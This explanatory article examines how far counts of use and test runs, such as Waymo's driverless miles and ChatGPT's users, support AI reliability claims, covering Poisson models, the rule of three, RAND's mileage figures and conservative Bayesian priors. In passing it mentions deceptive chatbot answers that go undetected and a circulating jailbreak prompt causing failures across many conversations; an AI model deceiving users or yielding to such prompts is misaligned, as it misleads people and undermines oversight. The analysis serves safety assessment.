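# Whether operating exposure and simulation counts can support reliability claims for AI systems

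## What do counts of use and test runs claim to show?

Operating exposure is the amount of use in which an AI system could have failed. Developers measure it in miles driven, hours run, trips completed or conversations held, and cite it, often alongside a count of simulated test runs, as evidence that a system is reliable. The practice is older than machine learning. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out that safety standards for conventional equipment include "proven in use" arguments, in which a manufacturer relies on a record of past operation.

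The best-documented count in AI comes from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company. According to Waymo's safety data page, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the vehicle through June 2026. They drove 92.1 million of those miles in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, and the rest in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo (2026) announced these figures on 24 September. The company calls these driverless miles "rider-only miles".

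Waymo also counts simulated miles, and these figures are much larger and much less exact. SiliconANGLE (2020) reported a total of 15 billion as of April 2020, with about 20 million more each day. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) reported only "billions of miles in virtual worlds". In August, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) mentioned "tens of billions" in a sentence about weekly driving, and it is unclear whether that is a weekly figure or a running total.

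Chatbot use is usually measured by the number of users. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), which followed a press briefing on 2 December by OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer. In June, OpenAI was still reporting monthly users.

Counts of use and test runs measure only exposure, not how often the system failed. They become evidence of reliability only once someone has decided what counts as a failure, looked for failures, and divided the number found by the exposure.

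Failures need to be divided by exposure because a growing fleet will have more crashes even if it drives better. Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road, while the crash rate per million miles fell, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Which failures are counted matters just as much. For IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reviewed 736 public-road crashes of self-driving vehicles and judged that only 22% were serious enough that a human driver would probably have had to report them to the police. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company's mileage was available. Cruise's 50 police-reportable crashes and Zoox's 10 could not be converted into rates, which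 require both a failure count and a measure of exposure.

### The terms, with one worked example

Waymo explains its statistics with an older slice of its own data, and the same slice will do for the definitions. A failure is an event of a stated kind that counts against the system; here it is a crash in which an airbag went off in any vehicle involved. Exposure in this slice is 71.1 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had 34 such crashes, so the failure rate, failures divided by exposure, was about 0.48 per million miles. (The unit and amount of exposure at the bottom of that fraction are the denominator.)

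A benchmark is the failure rate of whatever the system is compared with. Waymo's benchmark was 1.649 such crashes per million miles, the rate for human drivers in the places where Waymo operates.

The upper confidence bound is the highest failure rate compatible with the data at a stated confidence level, usually 95%. For 34 crashes in 71.1 million miles, it is about 0.64 per million miles. A true rate of 0.6 could plausibly have produced this result, but a rate of 0.9 would be very unlikely to produce so few crashes.

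The operational profile is the mix of situations a system meets in use, with the frequency of each. For a car, it includes road types, traffic and pedestrian density, weather, and hours of operation (Waymo, 2023). The cities in Waymo's data have no appreciable snowfall, so driving in snow has a frequency of roughly zero in its profile, and the 34 crashes provide almost no information about it.

### Failures as a Poisson process

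To get from 34 crashes to an upper bound one needs a model of how failures arrive. The standard model for counts of rare events is the Poisson distribution, which Waymo uses too. It rests on two assumptions: failures arrive independently of one another, and they arrive at a constant rate. If that rate is $\lambda$ per mile and the system drives $n$ miles, the expected number of failures is $\lambda n$, and the probability of seeing exactly $k$ of them is

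$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\lambda n}(\lambda n)^k}{k!}$$

A system whose true rate is one failure per million miles will fail twice, on average, in two million miles. But the probability that it won't fail at all over that distance is $e^{-2}$, about 14%, so roughly one in seven such systems would record no failures by luck.

Zhao and colleagues use a near-identical model, in which every mile has the same small probability of failure regardless of what happened in other miles. They acknowledge that this may not hold, but accept it as a workable approximation in many practical cases.

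The model needs only the average rate to be constant. Waymo notes that crash rates are generally higher late at night than during the day, but the average stays constant as long as the share of night driving does. The assumption becomes doubtful when the mix of driving or the software changes. Zhao and colleagues consider one possible defence of it. A simple safety subsystem, built without machine learning, could stop the car when something goes wrong, which might keep the overall failure rate low and steady while the learned driving software evolves. They call this only a first approximation, because new driving software makes new kinds of mistake for the subsystem to catch. They also know of an earlier statistical study in which accident rates of self-driving cars looked constant over time, but they don't consider it enough to justify the assumption.

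Failures may not be independent when every car runs the same software. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into the same closed construction zone on a California freeway, and it would be odd to count these as three independent failures. If failures always came in threes, 30 failures would amount to 10 separate events, and the uncertainty about the rate would be about 1.7 times as wide as the Poisson formula gives. Similarly, once a prompt that defeats a chatbot's safeguards circulates online, it can cause failures in thousands of conversations.

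### Four claims that run together

A developer who cites a large count may mean that the system has seen a lot of use, that its failure rate is below a stated number, that it fails less often than a benchmark, or that it will stay reliable in new places or after an update. Readers easily mistake one claim for the next, but each needs an assumption that the previous one doesn't.

Showing that a system has been used a lot requires only an honest count in a sensible unit, but even this can go wrong. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* points out that the 1.2 billion weekly users are people, not searches. One user may ask a single question a week, while another has given an always-on agent access to an email account. A count of users treats them as equal, although the second has far more opportunities to encounter a failure.

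A claim that the failure rate is below a stated number depends on the Poisson assumptions, or another model, and on detecting failures. If observers catch only half the failures, the true rate is twice the measured one. Detection is hardly a problem for airbags, since a car records the event, but it is a serious problem for deceptive chatbot answers, because the recipient may never find out about the deception. Adding another hundred million users does not fix this.

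The "95%" in such a claim describes how severe the test was, though it is easy to misread as the probability that the failure rate is below the bound. Zhao and colleagues explain it for a test without failures: if the true rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failure in that many miles would be at most 5%. Calculating a probability for the rate itself requires a prior, a probability distribution for the failure rate before the test, which is updated with the results. With few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior.

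Comparing a system with a benchmark requires two sets of data that match. The failure must be the same kind of event in both, observers must be about equally likely to detect it, and the operational profiles must be close. Waymo uses human crash data from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the parts of a city where its cars drive most, and corrects for the roughly 32% of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. With these adjustments, it reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. It cannot correct for time of day, because the mileage figures for human drivers are annual averages.

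The precision of such comparisons depends on how much data the smaller group has and how big the gap is, so the limiting factor is Waymo's own 271 million miles. The common objection that these are too few beside the trillions of miles Americans drive each year is therefore wrong. Waymo illustrates the point with a school exam. In a district where 300 of 1,000 pupils fail, a class of 20 with 10 failures has a rate well above the average, but the difference is not statistically significant. A class of 20 with one failure does differ significantly. If the district were a state of 100,000 pupils with the same failure rate, the confidence intervals would barely change.

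Passengers and regulators usually care about the claim that covers new places and software updates, which is the weakest of the four. Counts support it only if future operating conditions and software resemble past ones, or if a separate argument shows how much worse reliability could get.

Waymo's freeway service is one example. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that the company started on California freeways in November 2025, stopped freeway rides in May 2026 partly because its cars had tried to drive through construction sites, recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to the freeways in July. The incident with the three cars followed on 5 November, and a day later another car tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that California's Department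 of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its driverless operation there an "imminent hazard". Waymo's service on surface streets continued.

Waymo's published crash comparison covers only surface streets, because the company has driven few freeway miles so far. It therefore doesn't support conclusions about Waymo's driving in general. The July return relied on an update to work, but the problem recurred. Waymo says the two November incidents involved no injuries or collisions, so a count of injury crashes would have included neither, although the regulator saw enough danger to stop the service.

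### How much weight the record deserves

People who accept all of the above still disagree about what a long operating record is worth.

Some regard large exposure with few failures as the most direct evidence of reliability. Waymo puts this most strongly in its August lessons, writing that there is "no substitute for actual fully autonomous miles". It argues that billions of miles in simulation or under human supervision are not equivalent, because a car that drives alone meets novel situations that a simulator or a watchful human might mask. This argument is partly about how a system matures and only partly about proof. It is still a strong argument about proof, because a measured crash rate includes failures that nobody thought to test for, provided they happen often enough to show up.

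Zhao and colleagues use the term "ultra-high reliability", taken from earlier research, for requirements so strict that no feasible amount of failure-free operation could demonstrate them on its own. Their example of a likely safety target for self-driving cars is one fatal event in ten billion miles. A fleet that met this target would have a 97% chance of no fatal event over 271.3 million miles, and a fleet with ten times that rate would still have a 76% chance. A record with no fatal events over that distance would therefore do very little to distinguish the two fleets.

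Waymo concedes the point in practice by grouping deaths with serious injuries, because it has too few miles to find a statistically significant difference in deaths alone. The combined category gives a usable number, but the reader has to assume that deaths fall roughly as much as serious injuries do. That is plausible for cars, but there is not yet enough data to confirm it. So the two camps are largely talking about different failures, and a fleet can have excellent evidence on injuries and very little on deaths.

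A third position is that operating exposure matters only as one part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo also holds this position, though it is enthusiastic about real miles. It says it judges whether software is "safe enough" before each release, by reviewing it against acceptance criteria, and that its crash comparison is not meant to settle that question. The crash record provides a check after release. Zhao and colleagues express the idea mathematically. Their calculation starts with an assessor's confidence from design checks and simulation, then updates it with road miles.

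How much these counts can show depends on the rest of the argument, which is weaker for machine learning than engineers are used to. Zhao and colleagues say that nobody can yet prove the design of such software correct and that most established methods of assurance do not apply to it, so the argument has to rely more on operating evidence. Waymo argues that good results after deployment build confidence in its review process, and therefore in the results that process will produce in the next area. Its surface-street record supports that argument, but its freeway record does not, because Waymo has put driverless cars on California's freeways twice and both times the service stopped within about six months.

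## How much operation without failure does a reliability claim need?

Suppose a system has run for $n$ miles, hours or conversations without a single failure. Under the Poisson model, a system with a true failure rate of $r$ has a chance of $e^{-rn}$ of doing so. The 95% upper confidence bound is the rate at which this chance has shrunk to 5%:

$$e^{-rn} = 0.05, \qquad r = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

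Statisticians call this the rule of three. A thousand hours without failure support an upper bound of three failures per thousand hours, or about one every 333 hours. To show that the failure rate is below $r$, a developer needs $3/r$ units of exposure without failure. A claim of at most one failure in 1,000 hours therefore requires 3,000 hours without failure.

One failure doesn't make the record worthless, but it raises the bound. The bound is now the rate at which the chance of seeing at most one failure is 5%. With $m = rn$ for the expected number of failures, the equation becomes

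$$e^{-m}(1+m) = 0.05, \qquad m \approx 4.74$$

For two failures, we add $m^2/2$ to the terms in the bracket, and $m$ rises to 6.30. A developer who wants to keep the original claim needs 58% more total exposure after one failure and slightly more than double the original exposure after two, assuming nobody has changed the software in response. As failures accumulate, the bound moves closer to the measured rate. For Waymo's 34 airbag crashes, $m$ is 45.3, a third more than the count, and dividing it by 71.1 million miles gives the bound of 0.64 per million miles.

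### 275 million miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars for RAND, an American research organisation. Their benchmark was the 2013 US road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, based on 32,719 deaths in nearly 3 trillion miles of driving. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles are within 2% of it, but they would support such a bound only if nobody had died in a crash during those miles.

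The required distance rises to about 420 million miles at 99% confidence and falls to 64 million at 50%. Kalra and Paddock say the car industry sometimes uses the 50% level for vehicle components.

They present the 275 million miles as a lower bound, since real fleets will have fatal crashes. Fleets that are safer than human drivers would also often fail a test that allows no deaths. By design, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has a 5% chance of passing. But a fleet that is 20% safer has only a 9% chance, and one with half the human death rate has a 22% chance. Even a fleet ten times as safe as human drivers would fail about one time in four. A death during the test is therefore weak evidence about whether the fleet is safer than human drivers, and finding out takes a longer record that includes some deaths.

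### Measuring the rate and proving an improvement

Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet must drive to estimate its death rate to within 20%. The precision depends on the number of deaths. A count of $x$ random events varies by about $\sqrt{x}$, so the margin of error at 95% confidence, as a share of the estimate, is $1.96/\sqrt{x}$. For a margin of 20%, $x$ must be 96. At the human death rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving by the hundred test cars. Halving the margin to 10% would take four times as many deaths and miles. A safer fleet would have to drive farther for the same precision, for example 17.6 billion miles for a 20% margin at half the human death rate.

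Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers costs even more if the difference is modest. If $H$ is the human death rate and $\lambda$ the fleet's true rate, the formula in the report is

$$n = \lambda\left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{H - \lambda}\right)^2$$

The 1.645 limits the risk of declaring a nonexistent improvement to 5%. The 0.842 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of this size. For a fleet 20% safer than human drivers, $n$ is 11.3 billion miles, which the hundred cars would take more than 500 years to drive. Kalra and Paddock also give a figure of 5 billion miles, which leaves out the 0.842, but at that distance the test has only an even chance of detecting a real 20% improvement.

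The requirement is so high because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates. Over 11.3 billion miles, drivers at the human rate would cause about 124 deaths and the safer fleet about 99, and chance alone moves each count by about ten. For a 5% improvement, the gap is a quarter as wide and the requirement rises to 215 billion miles, which the report calls "almost ludicrous".

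The usual reply to RAND's pessimism is that a large improvement takes far fewer miles to demonstrate than a small one, which follows from the same formula. For a fleet with half the human death rate, the formula gives 1.1 billion miles, a tenth of the distance needed for a 20% improvement.

The reply is right that larger improvements take fewer miles to demonstrate, but the formula exaggerates the difference. It uses an approximation that, according to the report, requires more than 30 failures, and it predicts fewer than that for improvements above roughly 31%. For an 80% improvement it gives 177 million miles, which is too few because even a record with no deaths has to reach 275 million. Exact Poisson probabilities give about 13 billion miles for a 20% improvement, 1.8 billion for 50% and 580 million for 80%. An 80% improvement therefore takes about a twentieth of the distance that a 20%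 improvement does. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so an 80% reduction in injuries would show up in about 8 million miles.

These distances assume that the human rate is known exactly, but Kalra and Paddock point out that it isn't. Drivers fail to report many injuries and crashes, a single year's figures are only an estimate, and the death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Allowing for this uncertainty would raise the required mileage further. A weaker claim, such as that a fleet is at most slightly worse than human drivers, would require fewer miles, and regulators could accept evidence for it if they had reason to expect the fleet to be better.

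### The older result for critical software

Aircraft engineers had run into the problem more than two decades earlier, with much stricter targets. Critical systems in civil aircraft must have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) defends this number as reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a given critical system, and each aircraft has many of these systems.

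By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target takes 3 billion hours of operation without failure. That is about 340,000 years for one unit, or 34 years for 10,000 units running in parallel on the same software throughout.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA with a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 10 billion hours before its first failure. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take an average of 114 years, and one failure is too few for a useful verdict. To distinguish this system from one ten times worse, with a 5% risk of rejecting the good system and about a 1% risk of accepting the bad one, testers would have to wait for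 three failures, which would take an average of 342 years.

Developers usually fix faults as they find them in testing, so Butler and Finelli considered whether these repairs could shorten the testing needed. They extrapolated from a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet their target for a ten-hour mission after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years of running.

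Testing tends to find frequent faults early and leave rare ones behind. Littlewood and Strigini show this with test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total running time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure. After 130 failures, the estimated mean had grown by a factor of 3.6, but the total running time was 70 times the new estimate. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

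Engineers have also tried to avoid the problem with redundancy. Three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million executions and the versions fail independently, at least two fail together about three times in a trillion executions. Testing three moderately reliable programs would then support a claim of extreme reliability for the whole system.

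The assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently is weak, because different programmers make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. A test with no coincident failures would not establish independence at the reliability that aircraft need. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, testers could run the system for a hundred years and most likely never see a joint failure. Measuring how often versions fail together takes as much exposure as measuring the system's failure rate directly.

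### An even chance of another $t$ hours

A passenger or plant operator may care less about a bound on the failure rate than about how long the system will keep working. Littlewood and Strigini calculate this for an observer who knows nothing about the system except that it has run for $t_0$ hours without failure. They represent ignorance with a flat prior, which treats all failure rates as equally plausible before the test. After the test, the probability density for the rate $\lambda$ is $t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}$. At any given rate, the chance of surviving another $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$, and averaging over all rates gives

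$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

When $t$ equals $t_0$, the probability is one half. A system that has worked for 1,000 hours without failure has a 91% chance of working for another 100, an even chance of another 1,000, and a 0.1% chance of another million. To claim an even chance of a billion hours without failure, an observer must first see the system work for a billion hours without failure.

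This is consistent with the rule of three, because the same density puts 95% of the probability on failure rates below $3/t_0$. A system with a rate of exactly $3/t_0$ would have only a 5% chance of running another $t_0$ hours without failure. The density also includes much lower rates, at which the system would very probably survive, and the average chance over the whole density is one half.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that a flat prior is rather unrealistic, since engineers know something about how they built the system. But when the test is short, a strong conclusion has to come almost entirely from a more favourable prior. In one of their examples, an assessor wants an even chance of a million hours without failure after a test of only a thousand hours. The assessor must believe before the test that the system has a 46% chance of lasting a million hours, so the test adds almost nothing.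 For cars, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) finds that the prior can cut RAND's 275 million miles to 69 million or raise them to 476 million.

### What common targets require

The table shows the total exposure at which the 95% upper bound falls to the target rate. The injury and death rates are those of American drivers in 2013. The target of one fatal event in ten billion miles is about a hundredth of that death rate. Zhao and colleagues assume this improvement as a developer's goal to illustrate the calculation.

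| Target failure rate | With no failure | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million conversations | 3 million conversations | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |
| 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 6.2 million | 8.2 million |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 435 million | 578 million |
| 1 fatal event per 10 billion miles | 30 billion miles | 47 billion | 63 billion |
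| 1 failure per billion hours | 3 billion hours | 4.7 billion | 6.3 billion |

The conversation target looks easier to reach than the others. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users held one conversation a week, three million conversations would take about 25 minutes. The target is also much less demanding than it sounds, because a failure rate of one in a million would mean 1,200 failures a week at that volume.

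The hard part is establishing that three million conversations contained no failure. Testing an aircraft computer involves a similar difficulty, and Butler and Finelli remark that judging whether a program's answer is correct often takes much longer than producing it. If reviewers, human or automated, catch only half the failures, the same claim requires six million conversations with no detected failure.

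Cheap computing has made this the more common problem. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found the basic message of their argument still valid after 20 years, although faster machines now allow very long simulated tests. With enough test runs, they write, the doubt shifts to whether the test equipment and the method of judging results can be trusted. The level of reliability that can be demonstrated depends on the system and on how much evidence its developers can collect. Littlewood and Strigini reject the reading, which had become common, that one fixed limit applies to all software.

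### Are the RAND assumptions too simple?

In December 2025, safety engineers on the System Safety mailing list argued about the RAND report in a thread titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Peter Ladkin had started the thread after the security writer Bruce Schneier drew attention to the report in his newsletter.

Phil Koopman called the paper dated and wrote that every software update and every change in the environment could invalidate previous experience. He also wrote that the human benchmark varies widely and is hard to determine, and that companies have an incentive to pick a flattering one. He added that a system with a good average can still drive negligently or shift risk from some people to others. Derek Jones was harsher, writing that the paper relied on "simplistic assumptions" and that its authors had apparently chosen numbers to fit a conclusion.

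After reading the report, Ladkin found nothing outdated in its questions or calculations, but he complained that it cited neither Butler and Finelli nor Littlewood and Strigini. Lorenzo Strigini agreed that it is normally wrong to assume that the car and its conditions stay the same, but defended the assumption as a best case. If a developer's record is too short to support a reliability claim even under this assumption, which counts every mile in full, the claim is certainly too optimistic.

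Strigini's defence answers most of Koopman's objections. If updates make old miles less relevant, or if the benchmark is uncertain, a developer needs more miles than RAND calculated, so these objections don't support the view that the report's conclusion is too pessimistic.

Jones made a better point when he asked why RAND assumed a fleet of only 100 cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years, and called the 400-year figure "just silly". His arithmetic is correct, and the growth of commercial fleets has made RAND's timescales a poor guide to how fast miles accumulate. But a larger fleet doesn't reduce the number of miles needed or the number of deaths. By construction, a fleet no better than human drivers kills 96 people over 8.8 billion miles.

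Strigini replied that RAND was asking how to show that a car is safe enough before allowing it on the roads in large numbers, not whether a fleet already in mass use has proved safe. He compared this with certifying airliners. Accident statistics show in retrospect that most large types have been safe, but the regulator has to judge beforehand whether a new type will be one of the rare exceptions that kill many passengers before engineers fix the design. A fleet of 100,000 cars can show whether it has been safe, but only after someone has allowed it on the roads.

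Les Chambers took the strictest view of software changes, arguing that altering one line of code or one neural network parameter invalidates any claim based on safe operating hours. If he is right, each release must accumulate the failure-free operation shown in the table from zero. Even Jones's 100,000 cars would then have to run one unchanged version for 23 weeks without a death to reach 275 million miles.

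## Can other evidence reduce the exposure needed?

RAND's figure of 275 million miles applies when a fleet's driving record is the only evidence about it. Before a car first drives alone, developers already have test results, design reviews, simulated drives and experience with earlier products. An assessor can use Bayesian inference to include this evidence, expressing it as a prior and then updating the prior with the road miles.

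Suppose, for simplicity, that a fleet causes either one death or ten deaths per billion miles, and that it drives 100 million miles without a death. The chance of such a record is 90% at the lower rate and 37% at the higher rate, so the record multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 2.5. An assessor who began with even odds would now be 71% confident that the lower rate is the true one, while an assessor who began with odds of nine to one in its favour would be 96% confident.

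Real failure rates can take any value, so a full prior is a curve over all of them, and its shape matters when there are few failures. Zhao and colleagues compare two standard priors, both meant to be neutral. The uniform prior, which Littlewood and Strigini used, is flat, while the Jeffreys prior gives more weight to rates near zero. Being 95% confident that a fleet's death rate is no higher than that of human drivers requires 275 million miles without a death under the uniform prior, but only 176 million under the Jeffreys prior. This difference comes entirely from the choice of prior. After 43 deaths, the two priors give nearly the same answer. Zhao and colleagues warn that people often choose such curves for mathematical convenience, which adds unjustified assumptions.

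### The worst prior that fits a partial belief

Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial description of the prior distribution. Researchers developed it for conventional systems, such as nuclear plant protection systems, and for records without failures. Zhao and colleagues extended it to records with a few failures because self-driving cars sometimes crash.

The assessor states only that the failure rate has probability $\theta$ of being no higher than an engineering goal $\epsilon$, and that it is certainly no lower than some floor $p_l$, because a tyre can burst even on a car with perfect software. Infinitely many priors fit these two statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the developer's claim.

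The theorem identifies this prior. If the claim is that the rate is at most $p$, where $p$ is higher than the goal, the worst prior puts all its probability on two rates. One of them, $x_1$, lies between the floor and the goal and has probability $\theta$. The other, $x_3$, lies at the claim or above it and has the remaining $1-\theta$. At a failure rate of $x$, the chance of a particular record with $k$ failures in $n$ miles is

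$$L(x) = x^k(1-x)^{n-k}$$

and the assessor's confidence in the claim after such a record is at least

$$\frac{\theta\,L(x_1)}{\theta\,L(x_1) + (1-\theta)\,L(x_3)}$$

If there were no failures, $x_1$ is the goal and $x_3$ is just above the claim. These values make the record support the claim as little as possible, because a fleet that only just meets the goal is the least likely of the good fleets to have had no failures, and one that only just misses the claim is the most likely of the bad fleets to have had none. The worst prior leaves no probability between the goal and the claim, because fleets there would satisfy the claim.

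The calculation relies on the same assumptions as the Poisson model, so it applies only if the car and its driving conditions don't change. It also gives zero guaranteed confidence in any claim stricter than the goal, however far the fleet drives, because the assessor never stated any belief about rates that low.

Take the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles as the claim and a goal ten times lower, and suppose that nobody has died. Setting the confidence to 95% and solving for the mileage gives

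$$n \approx \frac{1}{p-\epsilon}\,\ln\frac{0.95\,(1-\theta)}{0.05\,\theta}$$

With 90% prior confidence, the logarithm is 0.747. Dividing it by the gap between the two rates, $9.81 \times 10^{-9}$, gives 76 million miles. To check this against the theorem, we can calculate how often each fleet would drive that far without a death. The fleet at the goal would do so 92% of the time, and the fleet just above the claim 44%. Weighted by 0.9 and 0.1, these become 0.828 and 0.044, and the first is 95% of their sum.

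With 50% prior confidence, 300 million miles are required, more than the classical 275 million. Zhao and colleagues set the goal a hundred times below the human rate, which changes the results only slightly.

| Prior confidence in the goal | Goal ten times below the human rate | Goal a hundred times below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million miles | 476 million |
| 50% | 300 million | 273 million |
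| 80% | 159 million | 144 million |
| 90% | 76 million | 69 million |
| 95% | none | none |

In the worked example, the method requires less driving than the classical test only if the prior confidence is above 56%, so it does not always help the developer.

In the check, a fleet slightly more dangerous than human drivers would pass the 76-million-mile test 44% of the time, but would pass the classical test only 5% of the time. The shorter test is weak on its own. It reaches 95% confidence with fewer miles because most of that confidence comes from the prior, which is legitimate if the evidence behind the prior is good.

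### Where would the 90% come from?

In the worked example, the assessor must be 90% confident that the fleet will cause no more than one death per 917 million miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at earlier systems that passed similar verification and starting with the fraction that turned out to have no safety faults after long use. The assessor would lower this figure to allow for doubts about the data, and could raise it if the new system ran without failure in simulation. They point out that some such confidence has to exist anyway, because nobody should test a car on public roads without it.

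*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) describes a theory behind this step for conventional software. Assurance work doesn't measure a failure rate, but it can make it more probable that a program contains no faults. The aviation standard DO-178C, for example, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software, and meeting them raises that probability. A program without faults never fails, so the probability of failure depends on the chance that faults remain. The paper proposed experiments to validate the theory, so even for conventional software the step from completed objectives to a probability still needed testing.

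Software that learns to drive is unlikely to be free of faults. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) cite persistent errors found in an evaluation of 16 leading pedestrian detectors on six datasets. They use such results to argue that the failure probability of a comparable system has a lower bound above zero.

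Zhao and colleagues therefore base the prior mainly on the simple safety subsystem that can stop the car, because engineers can verify it by conventional methods. This works best for dangers that are easy to detect, such as a failed sensor. To stop for a pedestrian the main software has missed, the subsystem must itself recognise the pedestrian, so it can no longer be simple. The monitor that Salako and Muhammad analyse is a classifier, which can intervene needlessly or miss a danger.

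The records of earlier fleets don't help much either. An assessor without any prior would need 2.75 billion miles without a death, about ten times what Waymo has driven, to establish with 95% confidence that even one earlier driverless fleet met the goal in the worked example. Estimating what fraction of fleets meet the goal would require records of similar length from several fleets. In 2019, Zhao and colleagues called how to support sufficiently strong priors for self-driving cars "an unsolved problem".

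The remaining source of evidence is expert judgement. Salako and Muhammad describe formal methods for obtaining it, in which experts consider scenarios of success and failure and say how much each would surprise them. Analysts have used such methods in American nuclear risk assessments for quantities that nobody could measure well enough. The methods make a judgement transparent and repeatable, but they don't uncover a correct number.

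If several values are defensible, Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation with each of them. In the worked example, lowering the prior confidence from 90% to 80% doubles the required mileage, and raising it to 95% removes the need for a road test. Few experts could tell these three levels of confidence apart, and a developer has an incentive to choose the highest.

The method is more convincing for modest targets. Zhao and colleagues consider vehicles that work in restricted areas, such as farms or industrial sites. The goal is one failure in 10,000 miles, and the claim to be supported is one in 1,000. With 90% prior confidence that the vehicle meets the goal, about 830 miles without failure are enough, compared with 3,000 in the classical test. An assessor can also check the prior, because 30,000 miles without failure show that a comparable vehicle met the goal.

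### What one death does to the result

Suppose the fleet in the worked example causes one death. The worst prior changes, because the good fleet least likely to have produced the record is now one at the floor rather than one at the goal. Zhao and colleagues set the floor at one fatal event in $10^{15}$ miles. A fleet that safe would almost never cause a death, so the death is strong evidence against it. The total mileage required rises from 76 million to 1.56 billion, about twenty times as much. In the classical test, one death raises the requirement from 275 million to 435 million miles.

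Prior confidence now makes little difference. An assessor who began at 50% needs 1.76 billion miles, only 13% more than one who began at 90%. The floor, which had no effect while the record was perfect, is now decisive. With a floor of one in $10^{12}$ miles, the requirement would be 921 million miles. If the assessor set no floor, no amount of driving would restore confidence, because a perfect car cannot cause a death.

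Zhao and colleagues report similar results for stricter claims. Supporting a claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death requires 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under the uniform prior. Supporting a claim of 8.72 per billion after 43 deaths requires 78.9 billion miles, compared with 6.4 billion under the uniform prior. They defend these differences as serving public safety.

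They also consider a company that blames a first death on bad luck and asks to continue testing. If the company had already driven extremely far before the death, the extra distance needed to support the original claim again approaches the average distance between deaths at the goal rate. That average is 9.2 billion miles for their goal and 917 million for the goal in the worked example.

Under the worst prior, a fleet is either almost perfect or slightly worse than human drivers, with nothing in between. No sensible engineer believes that, so using this prior may seem too harsh. Salako and Muhammad reply that the assessor doesn't have to believe it. The assessor could have held this prior, given the evidence, and better evidence would rule it out.

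Other evidence could most obviously support a higher floor. At the current floor of one fatal event in $10^{15}$ miles, all the driving in the United States would produce one about every 330 years. Even a fleet with perfect software would have a higher rate, because human drivers would crash into it. If an assessor could justify a floor of a hundredth of the human death rate, one death would raise the requirement to about 500 million miles, which is close to the classical figure. So the twentyfold increase results largely from how little the assessor has claimed to know.

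Salako and Muhammad show that a missing detail can also make the method too lenient. Their monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger, and a log may record a failure without recording its type. In their example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct classifications and then one error. Restoring the earlier confidence takes about 10 billion further correct classifications if the assessor ignores the type of error, but about 10 trillion if the assessor accounts for it. If the assessor accounts for the type but has set a floor only for errors overall, confidence falls to zero and stays there, because the worst prior then allows for the possibility that good monitors never make this type of error.

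### When a conservative method is too optimistic

A prior is conservative only for a particular question, statistical model and set of evidence. Zhao and colleagues show that the prior that gives the worst expected failure rate differs from the one that gives the least confidence in an upper bound, and that using one in place of the other produces results that are too favourable.

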